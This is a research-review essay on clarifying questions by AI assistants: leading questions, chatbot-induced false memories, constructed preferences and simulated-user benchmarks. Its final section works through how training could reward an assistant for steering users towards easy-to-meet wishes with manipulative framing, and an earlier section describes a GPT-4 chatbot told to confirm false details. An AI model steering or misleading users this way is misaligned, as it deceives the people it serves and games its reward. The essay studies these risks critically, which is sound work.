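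Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, studied how people feel about being questioned. Thirty-one people each talked to five health-coaching agents about a concern such as sleep or fitness, for a total of 155 conversations. The agents all used Gemini 1.5 Pro but had different instructions. Two mainly asked questions and held back their advice, two mixed questions with suggestions, and one mainly gave advice.

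About two-thirds of participants ranked one of the two mixed agents first. The mixed agents came first or second in 61% and 58% of rankings, the advice-giver in 42%, and the two questioners in 35% and 3%. People broke off 58% and 71% of conversations with the questioners before a natural end, compared with 16–19% for the mixed agents and 26% for the advice-giver. One participant said a long run of questions followed by a single suggestion made the conversation feel "one sided".

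The questioners' conversations were about as long as the other agents', with a median of eight or nine turns for all five agents. People also ranked the questioners well below the mixed agents at understanding their circumstances, even though the questions were meant to reveal those circumstances. People seem to have judged an agent's understanding by what it did with their answers, so an agent that only asked questions gave them little to judge.

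These agents followed instructions and had no special training in asking questions. The study is also small, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model. Still, the results give a reason to be careful with rewards that count useful questions but not useful advice. They also cast doubt on using judge models in place of users. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the same conversations, and on three of the four questionnaires its ratings matched the users' less closely than human coaching experts' ratings did. On the fourth, which covered motivation, neither the model's ratings nor the experts' matched the users' closely.

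### Two questions and a planted mistake

A few well-chosen questions can please people, but they may then check the answer less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Each participant made three of the decisions. Half received a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions with two options each.

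The researchers prepared every paragraph of the recommendations in advance so that the assistant's mistakes wouldn't affect their comparison of people's behaviour. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a firm requirement and an open preference. For a smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the matching question was whether the user would rather install the lock themselves or have someone else do it.

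The program assembled each recommendation from paragraphs that fitted the participant's answers. Where the assistant hadn't asked about a preference, the program picked one at random. Everyone got one correct recommendation and two that each broke one requirement. For example, a faulty recommendation for the lock let users install it themselves, as they wanted, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could see their requirements on the screen and could accept the recommendation or ask for changes.

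| | No questions | Two questions first | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt that it understood what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% | Yes |
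| Named the planted mistake when asking for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | No |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |

Trust in the assistant, the usefulness of the recommendations and the mental effort of judging them didn't differ significantly either. The figures for naming and noticing mistakes both suggest that people checked less carefully, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

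Acceptance rose by about as much for correct recommendations as for faulty ones. The gap between the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people didn't become worse at telling good recommendations from bad. Some of the increase was sensible, because recommendations that followed people's answers suited them better. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11%. A user who would have rejected the smart-lock plan because they wanted a professional to install it no longer had that reason to object, so they accepted the plan with its late delivery.

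Where the mistake appeared made a big difference. For the group that answered questions, the table divides the faulty recommendations by whether a question had touched on the part with the mistake.

| | No questions | Mistake away from a question's topic | Mistake close to a question's topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph alone | 57% | 59% | 72% |
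| Named the mistake | 38% | 37% | 23% |

The differences between the last two columns are all significant. When a mistake was outside the topics of the questions, people did about as well as those who had answered no questions. Nearly all the extra risk was in the parts the assistant had asked about.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People who answer a question about installation and then see their answer in the plan may feel that installation is settled. Or a paragraph that fits their wishes may look right to them whether or not they were asked about those wishes. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because the assistant's questions and the tailored paragraphs always came together. If the second explanation is correct, an assistant that remembered the preference from an earlier conversation might have the same effect without asking.

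We also can't tell from these results whether asking questions leads to more bad decisions overall, because the researchers fixed the number of mistakes. Suppose 20% of an assistant's recommendations break a requirement. At the study's acceptance rates, users who answered no questions would accept a faulty recommendation 7.8% of the time (0.20 × 39%). Users who answered questions would accept one equally often if only 15% of the recommendations were faulty (0.15 × 52%). Questions would therefore have to prevent a quarter of the faulty recommendations just to keep users from accepting more of them. A question that uncovers a missing requirement might do that, but a question about taste probably wouldn't.

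Factual errors are also harder to spot than these mistakes, because people have to check the sources to find them. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error, so the main study left factual errors out. But people may check more carefully when they have to live with the apartment or pay for the car, which no participant did.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own work most thoroughly on the topics it has asked about, since users are least likely to catch mistakes there. For the smart lock, it would compare the delivery date with the one-week deadline before showing the plan. The assistant could also ask the user to compare the finished plan with their requirements, though this would add one more question. The study didn't test either remedy.

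## Can the wording of a question change the answer?

The questions in Zheng and colleagues' study changed how carefully people read a recommendation. A question can also do harm earlier, by changing the user's answer. A *leading question* pushes the user towards one answer through its wording, options or assumptions. If the user goes along with it, the assistant learns something false about what they want and carries the error into its later choices.

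An assistant can easily ask a leading question without meaning to. If it has already ranked hotel X first, and hotel X lacks step-free access, it might check by asking, "You don't need step-free access, do you?" A guest who uses a wheelchair and hates making a fuss might say no.

| How the question leads | Example | A more neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in assumption | "Which day should the hire car start?" | "How do you plan to get around?" |
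| Suggested answer | "You don't need step-free access, do you?" | "Do you need step-free access, or are stairs all right?" |
| Closed list without the true answer | "Should the eulogy be solemn or funny?" | "What tone would you like for the eulogy?" |
| Order | "Sea view, garden view or the cheaper room?" | The same rooms in random order |
| Default | "I'll add breakfast unless you object." | "Breakfast for $15, or no breakfast?" |
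| Pressure to agree | "Most guests love this one. Shall I book it?" | "Would you rather have X or Y?" |

If an assistant asks what day a guest's car hire should start, a guest who hadn't planned to hire a car will find it easier to say "Tuesday" than to reject the question. Someone who wants a eulogy to be a plain account of a life may settle for "solemn" if the assistant doesn't offer "plain" as an option, and the assistant then records "solemn" as their preference. People may also judge the other items in a list against the first. When the assistant sets a default, it treats silence as consent. A guest who is told "most guests love this one" has to disagree with both the assistant and most guests to say no.

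### Wording and memory

The best-known evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses. Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* describes an experiment with 150 people who had watched a film of a car crash. The researchers asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and asked another 50 the same question with "smashed" in place of "hit". The remaining 50 weren't asked about speed. A week later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but people who had heard "smashed" were more likely to report it.

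In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus studied the effect of assumptions built into questions. In four experiments, 490 people watched films of fast-moving events, such as car accidents and classroom disruptions, and answered questions immediately afterwards. If a question assumed that an object had been in the film, people were more likely to say later that they had seen it, whether or not it had been there.

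Noba's *Eyewitness Testimony and Memory Biases* describes a 1978 study in which people watched a slideshow of a car hitting a pedestrian. Some then had to say how fast the car was going when it passed the yield sign, although the slides had shown a stop sign. The question is about speed, so the false detail attracts little attention. A coding agent could make the same mistake by asking, "Did the crashes start before or after you installed the March update?" A user who never installed the update might answer "after", and the agent could spend an hour on the wrong cause.

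Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues (2024) tried this with chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. One group took a memory test without first answering any questions about the video. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five mentioned the place where the robbers left their car, although they had come on foot.

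The second group answered the questions on an online form, and the third answered them in a chat with a fixed script. The fourth group talked to a GPT-4 chatbot, which also commented on their answers. It was instructed to confirm answers that accepted a false detail, often with some elaboration. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people reported remembering.

| Group | Immediately | One week later |
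|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The GPT-4 chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as asking no questions, but the wording of its questions explains only part of this. The same questions on a form doubled the rate, and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form. The rest of the increase came with the GPT-4 chatbot's comments on participants' answers. In one exchange, a participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, and the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

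After a week, the ratio fell to 1.8, because the group that answered no questions now reported nearly twice as many false details as before. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused the video with later suggestions or their own imagination. The memory test may have supplied some of those suggestions, since it asked everyone about false details such as the tattoo.

This experiment tested people's memory of a video, not their preferences, and used a chatbot that misled them on purpose. A hotel guest doesn't need to recall a past event to know whether they can climb stairs. The results apply most directly when an assistant asks about the past, such as when a fault first appeared or which medicines someone has tried. Few assistants have instructions to confirm falsehoods, but many praise and expand on whatever the user has just said, which could accidentally have a similar effect.

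Early questions can also protect a memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses to a mock event gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot, gave one to a person, or gave none. In an interview a week later, those who had given an account to either remembered more and made fewer mistakes than those who had given none. So the trouble in the robbery experiment probably came from what the chatbot asked and how it responded, rather than from talking to a chatbot.

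### Lists, agreement and defaults

Survey researchers have found similar effects on opinions. In experiments, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked comparable groups of people the same question in different wordings. They found that people often choose an answer from a list that few would volunteer if asked an open question, and that people can be more willing to agree with a statement than to choose it over its opposite. So a yes to "Shall I make it formal?" is weaker evidence that a user wants formal writing than a choice of "formal" over "casual".

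Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, tested an effect similar to that of a default option. A chatbot gave 756 people an imaginary choice about a job, a budget or an investment. In the job version, College A was prestigious and offered a fair chance of a permanent post, while College B had little prestige but offered a good chance. Some people read that both colleges had made them an offer. Others read that they already worked at one college and could stay or move to the other.

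Earlier paper-based studies had found that people favour whichever option they already have. The chatbot results matched those studies in two of the three scenarios when participants first had an easy conversation, in which the chatbot asked five yes-or-no questions about an unrelated topic. Other participants first had to do sums and memorise details. Their preference for the existing option tended to be stronger, as Pilli and Nallur had predicted, but it was significant in only one scenario.

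That is a weak reason to avoid offering a default at the end of a long, tiring set of questions. Only about 42 people saw each version of each choice, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The favoured option was also written into the story as a job the person supposedly had. People may react differently when an assistant picks the default itself, as in "I'll add breakfast unless you object."

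### What a misleading answer costs

In the first hotel example, where one guest in five needs step-free access, a truthful answer about access was worth 1.4. Suppose that "You don't need step-free access, do you?" makes half of the guests who need it say no. Out of every ten guests, on average:

- one needs access, says yes and gets hotel Y, worth 7;
- one needs access, says no and gets hotel X, worth 0;
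- eight don't need access and get hotel X, worth 10.

The expected result is 0.1 × 7 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.7, only 0.7 better than booking X without asking, so the wording has halved the value of the question. But an assistant that trusts the answers still values the question at 1.4. With a burden of 1, it asks and gets 7.7, when it would have got 8 by not asking.

If a share s of the guests who need access say no, the answer is worth 1.4 × (1 − s). With a burden of 1, the question does more harm than good when s is above about 29%.

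The assistant also becomes too confident. After a "no", it treats it as certain that the guest doesn't need access, although one in nine guests who say no does need it. An assistant that hadn't asked would still put the probability that the guest needs access at one in five, and might mention the steps when it confirmed the booking.

The assistant could also lead in the other direction by asking, "You'd prefer step-free access, wouldn't you?" Suppose this makes half of the guests who don't need access say yes. These guests, who are 40% of the total, each get Y instead of X and lose 3, so the value of the question falls by 1.2, from 1.4 to 0.2. Nobody ends up in a hotel they can't enter, but the average loss is larger than with the first wording because many more guests can be misled.

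Errors caused by leading questions also differ from random errors because asking again doesn't help. If half of the guests who need access said no by chance, a second question would catch half of those the first one missed. The two questions would be worth 1.05, before subtracting the burden. But if the wording caused the error, the same wording will probably cause it again. An assistant that treats the second "no" as independent confirmation will become more confident in the wrong answer.

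This loss doesn't show up in most training with simulated users. A simulated user with "needs step-free access" in its instructions will usually say so, however the question is worded. The assistant then gets the same reward for a leading question as for a neutral one.

### Counting leading questions

The most systematic checks come from studies of AI interviewers, language models that question people for academic or market research. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ran five of them with 450 people and with simulated participants. The interviews covered weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI in office work.

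Gemini 3.1 Pro read the transcripts in excerpts of ten turns and marked each of the interviewer's messages as leading if it suggested an answer, contained an assumption or otherwise steered the participant. To check these judgments, three experts in qualitative research also marked 100 excerpts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.68, and the model's agreement with their median judgment was 0.70. So the model was about as reliable as an expert, but experts often disagree about what counts as leading.

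The number of leading questions in the simulated interviews had a correlation of 0.98 with the number in the human ones, so developers could spot an interviewer that asks leading questions before it talks to anyone. The two numbers weren't necessarily equal, though, and Gemini counted both, so any kind of leading question it overlooks would be missing from both counts.

The simulated participants were also more suggestible than most. Those with poor memories were instructed to often accept details presupposed in a question, while those who knew the topic well would correct false assumptions. Training with simulators like these could penalize leading questions, as long as the reward depended on what was true of the user rather than on what the user said.

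In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) checked for leading questions in interviews with 70 workers about AI in their jobs. Half of the workers talked to the SparkMe system, which simulates how a conversation might continue before it chooses a question, and half talked to a rival, MimiTalk. A judge model scored each question from 1 to 3, with higher scores for less leading questions. SparkMe averaged 2.96 and MimiTalk 2.97, so at most about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's scored below 3. Only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's got the lowest score.

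Even those five were fairly mild. One asked a data scientist whether AI had made their expertise more valuable or reduced the need for some of their skills. That covers both directions but leaves out "neither". Another asked why a worker felt that none of their tasks were suitable for automation, which is leading only if the worker hadn't already said so. The researchers merged the top three points of the original five-point scale because their descriptions were so similar, which may have hidden some weaker cases.

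Five experts then read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. They rated how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions, and gave SparkMe 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20. The difference wasn't significant, and the experts' agreement was only 0.48. But their written comments also favored MimiTalk. They found its questions shorter and more neutral, and said SparkMe sometimes asked long or heavily framed questions that could restrict what people said.

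The experts also rated SparkMe clearly better at following up on people's answers. These two findings may be connected, because an interviewer that builds on earlier answers has more chances to suggest what the person should say. So does an assistant that bases its questions on a good guess about what the user wants.

Both audits count questions that look leading, but they don't measure how often those questions changed the answer. To measure that, researchers would have to ask comparable groups the same question in two wordings, as in the experiment with "hit" and "smashed". Some leading questions are harmless. Ivey and colleagues point out that some styles of interviewing use them on purpose. A question like "You'd like this in English, I assume?" will rarely mislead anyone, because a user who wants French will say so.

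Users can't be relied on to object to more delicate questions. In Ivey and colleagues' interviews, people who disliked a question about a sensitive subject such as discrimination often reported it or left a note in the survey afterwards, rather than telling the interviewer. Simulated participants tended to say outright that they didn't want to talk about it. Like the real participants, a guest who finds the access question awkward may not object to it and may just answer no.

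### Wording that leads less

One remedy is to start with an open question, such as "What does the hotel need to have?" The user can then mention a wheelchair before the assistant has suggested anything.

Some support comes from research on interviews with children, where guidelines generally favour open questions. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, 78 children aged six to eight watched a film and then answered questions from either a human interviewer or a researcher relaying ChatGPT's questions. Recommended questions drew out more correct information, whether ChatGPT or a human wrote them. ChatGPT asked fewer questions than the humans, but the same proportion were of the recommended kind.

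An open question can also miss things. If only 60% of the guests who need step-free access think to mention it, the open question is worth 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, only slightly more than the leading one. The assistant shouldn't treat a need that goes unmentioned as a "no", so when a fact could ruin the result, it should follow the open question with a direct, neutral one.

The simplest way to improve a direct question is to name both options, as in "Do you need step-free access, or are stairs all right?" The guest can then give either answer without contradicting the assistant. It also helps to describe the options at equal length and avoid hinting at which one is popular.

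Randomizing the order of options is less useful for an assistant than for a survey. If half of the people in a survey see option A first and the other half see option B first, the errors caused by order roughly cancel out in the average. But an assistant needs the right answer from one person, who sees only one order. A developer could still use random order to measure how much order matters, by comparing the answers of many users.

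Adding "neither" or "something else" fixes a list that omits the true answer, provided that the user explains what they want instead. "You decide" is for people with no preference. Without it, a guest who doesn't care about decor has to pick "modern" or "traditional", and if they pick "modern", the assistant may book modern hotels for years. But a tired user may choose "you decide" about something that matters to them. The assistant should then return to its earlier estimate of what the user wants, rather than treat the reply as proof that any option will do.

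Developers can also tell the model which mistakes to avoid. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) used interviews about how people choose apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. With little guidance, GPT-4o's follow-up questions were about as good as those of trained human interviewers. When its instructions named common interviewing mistakes, its questions were rated more relevant, clear and informative than the human ones. The raters didn't judge whether the questions were leading, and a leading question can still be clear and relevant.

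Finally, the assistant can read the answer back before acting on it. If this caught half of the guests' wrong "no" answers, the leading question's worth would rise from 0.7 to 1.05. But the GPT-4 chatbot in the robbery experiment also read answers back, with praise and invented detail, and people who talked to it had the most false memories. People also seem to check less carefully on topics they have already answered questions about, so "Great, no access needs!" would probably catch very few errors. The assistant should instead state the consequences of the answer, without praise: "I'll book hotel X. There are eight steps up to the entrance and no lift."

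## What if users have not yet decided what they want?

A neutral question about whether a hotel guest needs step-free access has a true answer, but the guest may have no view on decor until the assistant mentions it. If they then say "modern", that is a *constructed preference*, meaning one they did not hold before the conversation.

Many psychologists think people often form preferences while answering questions about them, whereas economists have traditionally assumed that the preferences already exist and a good question uncovers them. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic compares people valuing important, complex and unfamiliar things to the baseball umpire in a joke who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Baruch Fischhoff, another psychologist, had asked in the title of a 1991 article whether there is "anything in there" to elicit.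 In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998), Bettman, Luce and Payne argue that because consumers can process only so much information, they often lack clear preferences and build them to suit the task.

According to Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), most researchers take a middle position and think that people construct preferences when a choice is new to them.

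### Two bets in Las Vegas

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a classic experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino and published it in 1973. One pair of bets, played with 25-cent chips, was:

- the safe bet: an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24;
- the long shot: a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Each gambler first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*, because two ways of asking for the same preference produce opposite answers.

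The way a question is asked seems to affect what people pay attention to. When people set a price on a bet, they tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. In a later study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like film passes and dinners instead of money.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Other researchers later eliminated reversals in experimental markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few people get that much practice at decisions like choosing a wedding venue.

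Some parts of a preference can be stable while others are made up on the spot. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe a study in which people rated deaths from 34 causes as multiples of a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. The first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89 times, or $910,000 and $8,900. Across all causes, the two groups' multiples had a correlation of 0.94. So people had fairly consistent views about which deaths were worse, but apparently no dollar figure in mind.

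An assistant that asks "Which room would you rather have?" may therefore get a different ranking from one that asks "What is each room worth to you?" The value-of-information formula requires a single value for each outcome, and a user facing an unfamiliar choice may not have one.

### When the question creates the certainty

Information gain also assumes that the intent, θ, is the same before and after the question. Suppose that 40% of guests have a settled taste in decor, half for modern and half for traditional. The other 60% have no preference, so when the assistant asks, they pick a style at random and stick to it. The assistant starts at even odds and ends up certain, which is an information gain of 1 bit. But 60% of the guests who say "modern" had no preference before the assistant asked. The formula would give the same 1 bit if every guest had a settled taste, or if none did.

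This differs from the harm of a leading question. A wheelchair user who is nudged into saying "no" has given a false answer, whereas an undecided guest who says "modern" may well want modern from then on. The assistant is right to be certain of the guest's preference, but its question partly created that preference.

The rule that information can't hurt can also fail when users construct their preferences as they answer, because the assistant can ignore an answer but can't undo the question's effect on the user. Suppose only modern rooms are left, and undecided guests would each value one at 10. If the question gives half of these guests a taste for traditional rooms, and they now value a modern one at only 8, the average value falls to 9, even before counting the time guests spend answering.

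A question can also add value by getting guests to think about decor. If both styles are available and guests who have thought about decor value a matching room at 12 instead of 10, the question is worth 2. The ordinary formula can't produce either number, because it assumes that asking doesn't change how much a guest values a room.

### Shoppers who can't answer yet

Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that the depth of the lugs, the ridges on the sole, affects which terrain the boots are safe on. If an assistant asks what lug depth they want, they have no answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), which gives this example, argues that assistants should help users form preferences as well as ask about them.

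Their model of a user, CoPref, starts with a target item and a set F of features, such as price and material. At turn t, the user has preferences about only some of these features, and this smaller set, Sₜ, is the *preference state*. It grows when the assistant raises a feature in a suitable way. The model borrows three kinds of feature from economics:

| Kind of feature | Example | What adds it to the preference state |
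|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | Whether a film builds tension slowly | An example |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

Most simulated users, by contrast, have Sₜ = F from the start, so they can answer anything. As Saracay and colleagues point out, the best strategy with such a user is to ask about everything at once. In their own tests, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. After one user requested a film with "only mild action" and a strong female lead, it asked how strict several such wishes were instead of searching for films. (This shows that the model has the habit, but not that simulators caused it.)

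The researchers checked the model against real people by asking 25 participants about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer each question or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. But any written preference counted, and nobody was asked a second time without help, so some answers may have been casual guesses.

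The researchers then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. An assistant has up to five turns to talk with the shopper before it searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item that a real person had bought or rated highly.

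Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had every preference from the start, but only 27.6% when it had to talk to the shopper. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some needed examples or explanations. None of the five models got shoppers to form more than 54% of their possible preferences in any of the three areas. The models' instructions summarised the three kinds of feature, but no model explained technical features without being asked.

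Shoppers sometimes chose another item even when the right one was among the five. For clothes, GPT-5.2 recommended the target to 65% of shoppers, but only 56% picked it. Better descriptions would help, since GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of its examples with full catalogue entries.

The exact scores deserve some caution, because the program sorted features into types based on each person's past purchases, and some of the results were odd. For all 100 book buyers, it classified the author's name as a credence feature, which implies that readers need a technical explanation before they can prefer an author.

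A deeper limitation of CoPref is that the target fixes every preference in advance. The conversation only determines which preferences the shopper becomes aware of, so shoppers don't really construct them. Preferences never change once formed, so an assistant can't talk a shopper into wanting something else. CoShop can therefore test whether an assistant teaches users enough, but not whether it influences them too much.

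### Training for discovery

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains assistants with a similar kind of simulated user. Each user has a tree of wishes that run from vague to specific. A user who wants a poem about an animal might first discover that they want it to be about a pet, and then about a cat. They can't ask for a cat until the assistant suggests one or shows something close. The assistant's reward is 1 for each wish the user discovers, minus a penalty of at most 1 for a long reply.

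CollabLLM did slightly worse with undecided users than the model it was built from. It had learned to ask clarifying questions of users with settled goals, and it kept asking undecided users questions they couldn't answer. In creative writing, the best new version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 out of 100 for discovering what users wanted, compared with 39.0 for the original model when instructed to help users explore. The new version learned to offer several options when a user was vague and to develop a single draft once the user knew more.

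Seventy-five people then each tried one of three assistants on a writing task. With the trained assistant, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the instructed one. Each group had roughly 25 people, so the lead over the original model is about one person. One user said that the trained assistant "anticipated what I was thinking". It may have, but people who adopt a suggestion might also feel afterwards that they had wanted it all along.

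Kim and colleagues distinguish discovering wishes from constructing them more carefully than most. Their simulated users can only discover wishes they were already inclined towards. The researchers acknowledge that real users may start with no direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

### What users hadn't thought of

Questions can also remind people of things they care about but would have left out. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The study had 388 participants. GPT-4 questioned some of them for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like, and then predicted their judgments of new cases. Other participants wrote a description of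 their preferences instead.

GPT-4's predictions were better after yes-or-no questions than after written descriptions in all three areas, although the study was too small to be sure about the moral one. People said the questions raised more new considerations about bread and email addresses than about articles, probably because the first two have trickier borderline cases.

The people who wrote descriptions overestimated how much they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 at first and 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". They may have forgotten about universities, or may have had no rule until they saw the example. The final answer is the same either way, so it is hard to tell whether someone already had a preference or formed it during the test.

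Li and colleagues checked whether the questions had changed people's judgments. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said "yes" after talking to GPT-4 with the share who said "yes" after writing a description, and found no shift. This is reassuring, but a comparison of group averages would miss questions that pushed some people toward "yes" and equally many toward "no". Writing a description also makes people think, so neither group shows what people would have said without prompting.

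### Attributes first, examples later?

An assistant can ask about an attribute ("What kinds of films do you enjoy?") or about examples ("Would you prefer *Jojo Rabbit* or *What We Do in the Shadows*?"). In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) had 328 people choose between such replies in eight scripted scenarios, which ranged from vague wishes to specific ones. People mostly chose attribute questions early on and examples once the wishes were more concrete. Only 21% thought attribute questions would be enough in every situation, and 25% thought the same of examples.

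This result seems to conflict with CoPref, where examples help most when the user has no view yet. But most people can name a kind of film they like without help, so genre is usually a search feature in CoPref's terms. The first-time boot buyer may need to see some boots much sooner. Xia and colleagues also measured which reply people liked, not whether it led them to a better film.

Showing examples too early could narrow what the user considers, a risk that neither study measured. If the first three eulogies an assistant shows are all funny, the user may pick the one whose humor they like best without considering a serious one. Asking a broad question first, such as "What do you want people to remember about her?", lets the user set the direction. The assistant can then show examples that differ in ways that matter to them.

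### Help or undue influence?

When a user forms a preference during the conversation, the assistant can't avoid influencing it, and there is no earlier preference to check the result against. Gregory and colleagues faced the same problem in surveys about the value of wetlands and clean air. They concluded that survey designers should help people construct their values rather than try to uncover existing ones, and should defend their methods by the quality of the process. Slovic describes a similar argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who says that doctors help construct patients' preferences when they explain treatments, and should do so consciously but without dominating the patient. MacLean gives no simple rules for this.

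An accurate description can still be lopsided. Gregory and colleagues cite evidence that people give a minor attribute more weight when they can see it for every option but other details are missing for some. An assistant that accurately lists the decor of every hotel but the noise level of only a few could make decor seem important.

Showing the alternatives makes that harder, but someone still has to choose which ones to show. CoShop's clothing catalogue has 37,570 items, and the shopper sees five at the end. Accuracy and visible alternatives together would not be enough either. The gamblers in Las Vegas saw both bets with the correct odds, and most of those who chose the safe bet still put a higher price on the riskier one.

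Freedom to revise protects people only if they use it while a change is still possible. Kim and colleagues found a real change of mind in 4 of their 75 conversations. The other users may have been happy with what they had chosen, or they may have seen no reason to reconsider. In the markets that eliminated preference reversals, people could learn from repeated feedback, whereas someone who gives a eulogy has only one attempt.

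Endorsement on reflection is a harder standard for the assistant to meet, because the user has to approve of the preference after thinking about it. But the user's current preference affects that judgment, so a guest who has come to love modern rooms will naturally approve of loving them. The test is more demanding if the user also learns how the preference arose, for example that the assistant showed six modern rooms and one traditional one, and then sees a more balanced selection.

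For an important decision, the assistant could also ask about the same preference in two ways. A patient might first choose between two treatments and later rate each one separately. If the answers conflict, the assistant should say so and treat the patient as undecided, rather than pick the answer that fits its plan. Slovic also suggests having patients work out the reasons for their choice, since a strong rationale may protect them from regret.

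Developers can test for influence that no single user would notice. Suppose an assistant randomly shows some users modern rooms first and others traditional rooms first, and 70% of the first group but only 40% of the second end up preferring modern. The order changed the preference of at least 30% of users, even though every user might sincerely endorse their choice. That hardly matters for decor, but it would be alarming if the choice were between surgery and medication, or if training rewarded the assistant when users chose a particular answer.

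## Could training reward steering users towards wishes that are easy to meet?

An assistant can satisfy more users by doing better work or by getting them to want something easier to provide. Preference steering means changing what users want, or say they want, so that the assistant scores better. Clarifying questions are well suited to this because they come before the work starts and look like help.

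### The arithmetic of an easier wish

Suppose people ask an assistant for a eulogy. On arrival, 60% want one built from their own stories about the person. That is hard to write, and the assistant satisfies these users 40% of the time. The other 40% want something short and traditional, and the assistant satisfies them 90% of the time. If it asks a neutral question about what they want, its average score is

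0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60.

Now suppose it asks, "Shall I keep it short and traditional? Most families prefer that." If this wins over half of the people who wanted stories, 30% of users still have the hard wish and 70% have the easy one. Scored by what users want at the end, the assistant gets

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75.

Scored by the wish people arrived with, and assuming that a short eulogy is worth nothing to those who switched, it gets

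0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.48.

To gain the same 0.15 through better writing, the assistant would have to raise its success with the hard eulogies from 40% to 65%. Rewording one question is probably much easier to learn. The leading question raises the expected score from 0.40 to 0.65 with a user who arrives wanting stories, so an algorithm like GRPO would tend to reinforce it. The gain from the leading question shrinks as the assistant improves. If the assistant could satisfy 80% of the hard wishes, the same question would add only 0.03 instead of 0.15.

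Valuing the short eulogy at nothing is harsh. Suppose it is worth v to the people who switched, on a scale where the eulogy they first wanted is worth 1. The score by original wishes is then 0.48 + 0.27v, which exceeds 0.60 when v is above about 0.44. So some users would be better off switching, because the assistant will probably botch what they asked for. But the assistant could tell them that instead of saying "Most families prefer that", which hides the real reason.

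The figure of one half is invented, but wording can influence people. In an experiment with 120 participants, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that manipulative framing changed behaviour. Appeals to authority worked best, and people took longest to recover from them. Users may not notice the steering, since Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions can make people more satisfied and less careful.

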